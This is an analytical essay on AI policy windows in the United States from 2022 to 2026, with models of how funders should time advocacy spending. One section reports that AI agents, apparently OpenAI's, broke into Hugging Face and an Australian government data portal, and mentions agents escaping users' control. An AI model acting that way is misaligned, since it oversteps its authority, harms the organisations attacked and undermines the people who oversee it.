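The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles, in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT accelerated a discussion that had already begun. Best, Robles and Mallinson (2024), in *The future of AI politics, policy, and business*, wrote that AI had "burst onto the public consciousness" over the previous two years. They pointed out that people could use ChatGPT without writing code, which gave a much wider public direct experience of AI.

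Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* counted 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, a rise of about 74%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and Britain held the first international AI safety summit a few days later. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

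President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but AI continued to draw legislators' attention. The next edition of Stanford's index reported that legislative mentions had risen by another 21% in 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or about 12%. CCIA has some interest in a high count because it wants a single national standard, but even a much lower count would show a lot of legislative activity.

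The states also defended their right to act. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The 2025 reversal was therefore mostly federal.

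### The second jump, in 2026

Hackers attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI later concluded that the hackers were probably its own agents (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

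Congress was already interested in AI legislation before the attack. On 4 June, more than a month earlier, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had joined the "growing ranks" of members with a plan for regulating AI. The intrusions may have made officials more willing to act, but they can't explain why these two members already had a draft.

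The White House and foreign governments responded in the autumn. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported in September that a new dialogue between the United States and China would meet by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) described the accord as legally unenforceable.

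The diplomacy produced few concrete commitments. In September, Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. The next day Trump said that they would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what these would be or when the countries would negotiate them. It also linked the timing to a series of technology outages in the United States, so the agents' intrusions weren't the only pressure on him.

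US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed in the Shenzhen talks that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Biden and Xi had made a similar statement in November 2024, when they affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Their governments had held talks on AI in Geneva that May. US–China talks on AI thus followed both jumps in attention, under presidents of different parties.

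Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. This is strong evidence of public interest, but much of that interest concerned electricity bills and pollution. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from data centres' costs. Someone who worried mainly about losing control of AI could easily have mistaken these results for support for their own proposals.

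The main bill on the most advanced models is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on these developers. On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. It would also require companies to disclose when they use AI to build better AI with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

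By early December Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were regulating AI without one. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

| Period | Sign of attention | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|
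| 2016–2020 | 63 federal strategy documents | Mostly research, training and data policies in the United States |
| November 2022–2024 | Mentions in legislatures up about 74% in 2023 | Biden's executive order; the EU AI Act |
| 2025 | 1,134 American state bills | 131 state laws by one count, but Trump revoked Biden's order |
| 2026 | 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres crucial or major | A voluntary accord, a US–China dialogue and more state laws |

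The indicators show that policy attention to AI rose more than once, but they measure different things, so they can't establish whether it was greater in 2026 than in 2023.

### Leicht's diagnosis of the first window

Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (December 2024) that the opening after ChatGPT had been too small for what advocates tried to do with it. He pointed to the veto of SB 1047 and the danger that Trump would undo Biden's order. The European Union had passed its AI Act, but Leicht thought this had used up a lot of political goodwill.

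In Leicht's explanation, advocates got their chance before most of the harms they feared were visible, so they asked for rules on systems that didn't yet exist. To justify strict rules, they had to describe alarming scenarios. They usually added careful qualifications, but officials remembered only the scenarios. Leicht thought that warnings about AI-assisted biological weapons had already damaged some advocates' credibility, when later evidence suggested that the immediate risk was limited.

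Rules on future technology also impose costs immediately, while few people notice the benefits. This makes opposition easy to organise, and the opponents already know each other when the next proposal comes. Advocates had also gained controversial allies. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, for example, supported SB 1047, which let critics portray the bill as an attempt to protect jobs.

Leicht would have used the first window to build and protect institutions such as the government AI safety institutes, which met much less resistance. When the next window opened, officials would have had expert bodies they already trusted. He recognised that this advice depends on how many windows there will be. He wrote that if advocates thought the first window was their only one, they should, if anything, have committed more to it. He also assumed that dangers would grow fairly smoothly, with some warning before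 the worst ones.

Events in 2026 have so far supported Leicht on the most important point, since another period of attention followed a visible harm of roughly the kind he expected. One of his examples of a technology that didn't yet exist in 2022 was an agent that could escape its users' control. After July 2026, advocates could point to real intrusions. Any damage their earlier warnings had done to their credibility wasn't enough to keep the subject off the agenda.

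His prediction about the opposition has been less accurate. The opposition won in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill much like California's SB 53. A House committee approved it without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" in February 2026 and it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). But industry groups lost elsewhere. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked him to veto it. In addition, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws.

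The parties have also not split as neatly as Leicht feared. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff observe in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan. In Utah, a Republican White House opposed a Republican's bill. In November 2026, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. They intend it to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems fail, which would give Congress some policy capacity of its own.

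The institutions Leicht favoured were also vulnerable. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, dropping the word "safety", and gave it a mission closer to promoting American industry. The institute still outlasted Biden's order, and Leicht could fairly reply that the institute's association with the order had made it a target.

The larger objection to Leicht is that the failed proposals of 2023 and 2024 turned out to be useful, in a way that looks very much like what Kingdon called softening up. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report helped shape SB 53. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations appeared in Biden's order, SB 1047 and SB 53, and then in the Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act. The Utah bill also reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year, as California had.

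Perhaps quieter work inside the safety institutes would have produced the same ideas and made fewer enemies, but we can't rerun what happened in California to check. Still, Leicht's account probably undervalues failed bills. His own standard was whether comprehensive safety legislation would be more likely by 2028, and nobody can judge that yet.

### Two windows, one window or only attention

In Kingdon's theory, a policy window requires more than attention. A researcher counting two windows would want evidence that the chance of a decision fell between them and then rose again.

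The American presidency fits this description fairly well. Biden was able to act alone in 2023, and did. That window closed in one of the standard ways, when the people who had made his action possible left office in January 2025. By late 2026 Trump was at least willing to sign an accord and talk about guardrails. This will have been a second window if binding rules follow, and only a long public discussion if nothing more does.

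Congress has paid attention to AI but has so far passed no comprehensive legislation on it. It has passed narrower laws, such as the 2025 Take It Down Act against non-consensual sexual images, including AI-generated ones. The FRONTIER Act may reach a vote in 2027, but most bills with bipartisan sponsors never become law. The voluntary September accord hasn't satisfied everyone in Congress, since Trahan strengthened her bill less than two months later.

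State legislatures have had something closer to one long policy window. They considered AI bills every year from 2023 to 2026, and California passed its most important frontier law during the federal reversal. Local politics affected what they did, in ways that had little to do with ChatGPT or rogue agents. According to Best and colleagues' summary, Parinandi and colleagues found that states were less likely to adopt AI legislation when unemployment and inflation were high, and that Democrats were more supportive of bills with consumer protections.

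Baumgartner and Jones would look for other signs: a new policy image, a change in who makes the decisions, and policy changes much larger than usual. The first two are visible. In the 63 documents from 2016 to 2020, officials treated AI mainly as a source of growth and relied heavily on experts. Experts appeared in 57 of them, while only 24 contained a concrete call to engage the public. By 2026, voters were deciding directly on data centres, and state legislators were arguing with the White House over who should regulate developers.

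Members of Congress have also begun to disagree over which venue should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January 2027, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. A new panel would give AI specialists an obvious place to take their proposals, whereas existing committees would each treat AI as part of an older subject, such as energy or trade.

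The third sign is weaker because, although about a hundred state laws in a year is a lot, many deal with narrow matters, and federal law has changed little. On this theory, the period since 2022 could be the start of a single punctuation. An observer halfway through the collapse of the nuclear monopoly might also have seen two bursts of attention and wondered whether either would matter.

For a funder, the labels matter less than the fact that useful chances came back. In the United States, a prepared group could influence AI policy in other years besides 2023. This is good evidence against treating the first burst of attention as the last, but it doesn't settle whether another opening will follow the one in 2026. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 can accept this history and still think the present opening is the final one.

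The fight over state laws is perhaps the best support for the idea that one burst could outweigh the rest. If Congress bars states from regulating AI developers, it closes the most active venue for as long as the ban lasts. A three-year freeze imposed in November 2022 would still have been in force when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Fiefia told a panel in December 2026, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The ten-year ban that the Senate rejected would have kept the states out until 2035. Trahan's revised bill would instead set a national minimum that states could exceed, so the first federal law might either close later windows or leave them open.

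### European and American timetables

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about 19 months before ChatGPT's release. When attention to AI jumped, European legislators already had a bill to amend, and they added rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. They reached agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. At that point the United States had an executive order, which the next president revoked.

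This is some evidence for having a proposal ready, though Commission officials prepared it and the Act was mainly about other uses of AI. Safety advocates then worked to add general-purpose models to a bill they hadn't designed. This suggests that a group can benefit from somebody else's preparation if it knows the process well enough to offer an amendment.

The European work also continued after the vote. During 2025, while the Trump administration was undoing Biden's policy, European officials and outside experts were writing a code of practice for general-purpose models. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Each step gave supporters and opponents another chance to change what the law would require. A funder with staff in both Brussels and Washington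 would have had useful work in Brussels in 2025, when the prospects for US federal policy were poor.

The first American burst of attention lasted almost two years, from the release of ChatGPT to the veto of SB 1047, which suggests that bursts are not always short. An organisation founded as late as January 2023 could have hired people in time to comment on Biden's executive order and work on the California bill, though earlier preparation would still have helped.

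Openings within these periods can be much shorter. On 29 October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. The scandal increased pressure to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Drawing on four bills they had already introduced, members of Congress tried to attach restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually finishes in December. By 1 December the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions, but Congress had not settled the final text.

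Nobody could have founded a think tank, earned officials' trust and drafted a chip bill in those few weeks. Advocates of export controls had an unexpected scandal, a scheduled bill and a finished proposal, much as Kingdon would have advised. But a group that missed the 2026 defence bill could try again with the 2027 one.

Short grants are poorly suited to this record. A two-year grant that began when ChatGPT appeared would have ended in November 2024, more than a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face. An organisation that lost its staff when the grant ended would have had to rebuild during the second burst, even if it had spent the money well.

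## A calculation of when one window deserves the whole budget

The risk of spending a whole budget on one policy window depends on how likely another is to open before it is too late. The small model below illustrates how much that likelihood matters. Its inputs are assumed, so its results are not forecasts.

### How many windows to expect

Suppose windows open at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and a funder has T years before transformative AI makes further policy work irrelevant. If the windows are independent of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

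- Chance of no window = e<sup>−λT</sup>
- Chance of exactly one = λT × e<sup>−λT</sup>
- Chance of two or more = 1 − (1 + λT) × e<sup>−λT</sup>

If λ is 0.2, a window opens every five years on average. Over five years λT is 1 and e<sup>−1</sup> is 0.368, so the chance of two or more windows is 1 − (2 × 0.368), or 26%.

| Windows per year (λ) | Years left (T) | No window | Exactly one | Two or more |
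|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 2% | 7% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8% | 21% | 71% |

With λ at 0.2, a second window is unlikely over five years but very likely over 20, so whether one window deserves the whole budget depends on the AI forecast. Anyone saving up for a single expected window also risks that none will open, which over five years is as likely as exactly one opening.

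The two jumps in attention to AI since 2022 came just over three and a half years apart, which would put λ between 0.2 and 0.5 if both were windows. But one interval is hardly enough to estimate a rate. Large increases in federal spending on higher education came about once every 12 years, and at that rate the chance of two or more in five years is about 7%.

Real windows are probably not independent either. The spillover Kingdon described would make them cluster, while a law that satisfies officials could delay the next window.

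### Time to build capacity

A group can't use a window that opens before it is ready. Suppose capacity takes three years to mature, after which the field wins 30% of windows. With λ at 0.2 windows a year, the field then wins an average of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 times a year.

If the field takes three years to get ready, a five-year horizon leaves two usable years, so the chance of at least one win is 1 − e<sup>−0.06 × 2</sup>, or 11%. A 20-year horizon leaves 17 usable years and a 64% chance. If the field were ready from the start, the chances would be 26% and 70%. The delay therefore removes more than half of the chance over five years but less than a tenth of it over 20.

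Short timelines therefore weaken the case for capacity that takes a long time to build, as well as the case for waiting. A group that needs six months to prepare but wins 15% of windows has a 13% chance of at least one win over five years, slightly better than the slower group's 11%. Over 20 years its chance is 44%, far below the slower group's 64%. The slower group is the better choice if the horizon is longer than about five and a half years.

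*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point without a calculation. It notes that some heads of leading AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, warns that many preparations may not mature by then, and recommends investments that are useful across scenarios. Expanding existing organisations can shorten the delay, which is an advantage of the money that funders spent before 2022.

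### Keeping half the budget in reserve

Now suppose the first window is already open and the funder has to decide how much to spend on it. Assume the chance of success rises with the square root of spending, so doubling the money raises the chance by about 41%. Let the value of spending the whole budget on one window be 1.

If the funder spends half, it gets √0.5 = 0.707 from the first window. It gets another 0.707 if a second window opens, which happens with probability p. Holding half back is better than spending everything when

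0.707 + 0.707p > 1, which means p > 0.414.

The second window therefore needs more than a 41% chance of opening in time. With t years left, that chance is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>, which reaches 0.414 when λt is 0.535. That takes 0.535 ÷ 0.2 = 2.7 years at the lower rate and 0.535 ÷ 0.5 = 1.1 years at the higher one.

The first outcome may also make later ones less valuable, for example by creating an agency or barring states from regulating AI. If it halves their value, the condition becomes

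0.707 + (0.5 × 0.707p) > 1, which means p > 0.828.

| Value of a later success | Chance of a second window needed | Years needed at λ = 0.2 | Years needed at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 41% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Half the first | 83% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

A funder that expects transformative AI five years after the first window opens should therefore hold back half its budget rather than spend it all if later successes are worth as much as the first. If they are worth half as much, it should hold back half only at the higher rate. If the first outcome removes more than about 59% of the value of later ones, the funder should not hold back half even if a second window is certain.

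These calculations count a win in each window separately, so they suit a funder that wants several laws. If the funder needs only one win, and spending the whole budget on the first window gives a 30% chance of it, holding half back is better only if a second window has more than about a 53% chance of opening.

The reserve need not be half the budget. With λ at 0.2 and five years left, the chance of a second window is 63%, and the best reserve under the square-root rule is about 29% of the budget. If later successes are worth half as much, the best reserve is about 9%. Under this rule, the best reserve never falls to zero while a useful second window is possible, because the first dollar set aside for that window does more good than the last dollar spent on this one.

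The square-root rule therefore excludes the single-window bet almost by assumption. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also uses a square-root valuation, in a model of when to pay for safety research, but nobody has measured how well the rule describes advocacy. If success were proportional to spending, a funder should spend everything on the first window unless the second was worth more even after allowing for the chance that it never opens. The same may be true if a campaign below some minimum size achieves nothing, because half the money needed for a national campaign might then be wasted.

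The lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues gives weak support to diminishing returns, since groups with far more resources did only somewhat better. But the study compared different groups, so it doesn't show what happens when one group's budget doubles.

The calculation also assumes that money spent on the first window has no effect in the second. That is roughly true of advertising, but staff hired for the first window may stay and keep their contacts. If at least a quarter of the spending carries over to the second window, holding back half the budget is never better than spending it all, although holding back less than half may be. A funder that spends its whole budget on lasting organisations is therefore also investing in the second window, provided someone can keep paying the salaries.

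Capacity loses value as circumstances change. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes this loss in a model of when to pause AI development for safety research. Earlier research protects more of the path to advanced AI, but less of that research is still useful when a given later AI system arrives. In the paper's model, waiting is better only if the extra protection later outweighs what developers lose by leaving the earlier period less protected. Policy contacts can also lose value, for example if a friendly committee chair loses the next election.

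### Uncertain timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord considered which kinds of work to do early in an essay from July 2014. As Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, pointed out, people are "nearsighted": they can't see distant threats clearly, so they may work on the wrong one or choose the wrong remedy. This favours doing specific work later. He listed several reasons to do other work sooner:

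- A change of course helps more the earlier it comes.
- Training and better organisation pay off for longer if they come early.
- Recruitment and fundraising can produce more labour later. Ord thought one early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred later hours.
- Some projects have stages that people can't complete at the same time, so somebody has to start early.

Ord thought it quite plausible that nearsightedness could make specific early research less than a tenth as valuable as the same work done later. Flexible resources such as money, advocates and political influence lose less value, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. This supports funding people and institutions before funding a campaign for a particular AI law. But when he wrote, the median expert forecast for human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, so he was planning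 for several decades.

Ord now expects transformative AI sooner than he used to, but he is very uncertain about when. His *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to have an effect, such as a book, keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

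Even people known for short timelines usually spread their estimates widely. Ord takes the distribution of one such forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, and calculates what it implies for each American presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. That implies a 72% chance that at least one new term begins before transformative AI arrives, and changes of government can open policy windows.

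A funder should average the probabilities across such a distribution rather than calculate one probability from the average T. If T is equally likely to be five or 20 years and λ is 0.2, the chance of two or more windows is about 59%, the average of 26% for five years and 91% for 20. Using the average T of 12.5 years would give 71%.

An unlikely long horizon can also account for much of the chance of a win. Suppose a funder thinks there is an 80% chance that T is five years and a 20% chance that it is 20. Slow capacity, which takes three years to build, then has a 22% chance of at least one win (0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 64%). More than half of that chance comes from the 20-year horizon.

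The opposite argument is that work on early arrival is more neglected. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied to Ord that many people will have time to work on risks that come late, but only those working today can do anything about risks that come early. With diminishing returns, an extra person therefore achieves more in the early case. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the following 50, using the median guesses of a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

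- The early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one.
- Work on the early case was 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see more clearly what would help.
- The late case would receive ten times as many resources in total.

If present work doesn't affect how much others do later, work on the early case is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable as work on the late case. Cotton-Barratt then assumed the opposite, that work attracts more work and so grows exponentially. The result then depends on the ratio of work already done on the two problems, and the median guess for that ratio was three. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late case is about one and a half times as valuable.

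The individual guesses varied enough to reverse either result, and Cotton-Barratt didn't treat his models as conclusive. He suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for the two cases. Policy capacity partly fits both models, since an adviser can influence a bill this year and also train successors.

Ord grants that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later. But he suspects, without being sure, that people in the field undervalue work that takes five years or more, and that they may be betting on advanced AI arriving early rather than just hedging against it.

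### Patient money and other people's money

The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for waiting, which he explained at length in a podcast interview about becoming a "patient philanthropist" (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). American shares have returned an average of more than 7% a year over the past century. At that rate money roughly doubles every decade and multiplies about a thousandfold in a century. Later donors will also know more about what works, and some future moment will probably be more pivotal than the present one.

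Trammell accepted that AI could be an exception. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if transformative AI is coming soon, within the next decade or so, there is a "very important and fleeting opportunity" to spend. He thought the case for spending quickly became ambiguous for longer timelines. Compound growth, the main reason for patience, also adds little over a few years. At 5% a year, a reserve grows by 28% in five years, which raises its effect by only 13% under the square-root rule.

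Trammell's later paper, *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2024), models two funders who support the same cause but differ in how patient they are. In the simplest versions, the less patient funder pays for everything early and the more patient one pays for everything later. Funders who disagree about AI timelines would probably divide the funding similarly, although they could also try to settle the disagreement with evidence.

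Suppose, under the square-root rule, that a large funder controls 90% of the money and spends it all on the first window. A small funder with the other 10% can raise the total value there from 0.949 to 1, a gain of only 0.051. If it waits and spends alone on the second window, its money produces a value of 0.316 if that window opens. Waiting is better for the small funder if the second window has more than about a 16% chance of opening.

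This suggests that small funders should look at what the largest ones are doing before they join a rush. The largest funder has less freedom, because few others in AI policy have enough money to replace it. Donors including Jaan Tallinn helped start a fund for patient philanthropy, but it began with only $1 million (Inside Philanthropy, 2021). Trammell expected the fund to do the most good after a sharp rise in need or a fall in other funding.

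Other models suggest how quickly funders should spend if they don't wait for a window. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) treats all AI risk funders as a single funder and looks for the spending schedule most likely to make advanced AI go well. The best rates were mostly between 5% and 35% of capital a year, with the highest rates under the assumptions that the median arrival date was 2030 and safety was hard. Even at 35% a year, the funders would have about 27% of their money left after three years, ignoring investment returns and new donations.

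Cook and Corlouer also allowed for a "fire alarm", a short period in which funders know that advanced AI is close and spend what they have left. Spending 10% of their money over six months after such an alarm improved the model's measure of success by 36% compared with having no alarm. Part of that gain comes from knowing the date, which a funder watching for policy windows usually can't predict.

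In the simpler model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with aggressive timelines. With short timelines, the two models' rates can therefore differ by a factor of seven. Neither model treats policy windows as separate events, so both are better evidence about the general pace of spending than about how much to spend on a particular bill.

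### Concentrating or spreading

The case for spending the whole budget on one window is strongest when there is a deadline and the first rules last. Suppose AI capabilities advance quickly, leaving only two years to act after the present window opens. At λ = 0.2 there is only a 33% chance of another window in that time, so spending everything beats holding back half. If the first law also halves the value of later ones, the best reserve is under 3% of the budget. Influence may also become more expensive, as Cook and Corlouer assumed, because more companies and interest groups compete for it, so a dollar may do more if spent before they arrive.

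Recurring windows are a strong reason to spread the budget. Another reason is that a funder often can't tell whether an opening is real. If there is an even chance that Congress is seriously considering a bill, spending everything has an expected value of 0.5, and holding half back is better if the chance of a later, genuine window is at least 21%. At λ = 0.2, that chance reaches 21% in about 1.2 years.

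Groups also make mistakes, so the first law may have loopholes or do harm, and correcting it takes money. If this need, or experience from the first campaign, makes spending in the second window a quarter more valuable, the required chance of that window falls from 41% to 33%.

The decision therefore depends mostly on the expected number of further windows before the deadline (λ times the years left) and on how much the outcome of the first window reduces their value. Holding back half the budget is better than spending it all if a funder expects more than about 0.53 further windows worth as much as the first, or more than about 1.76 if they are worth half as much. The funder can use AI forecasts to estimate the years left, and studies of past policy can help estimate λ and how long early rules last.

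Advocates can influence how long those rules last. If Congress sets a law to expire, as it did with parts of the PATRIOT Act, it creates a later window on a known date. A federal law that lets states adopt stricter rules also lets advocates try again at the state level. Advocates who expect to get some details wrong should want such provisions, but these clauses also give opponents another chance to weaken the law.
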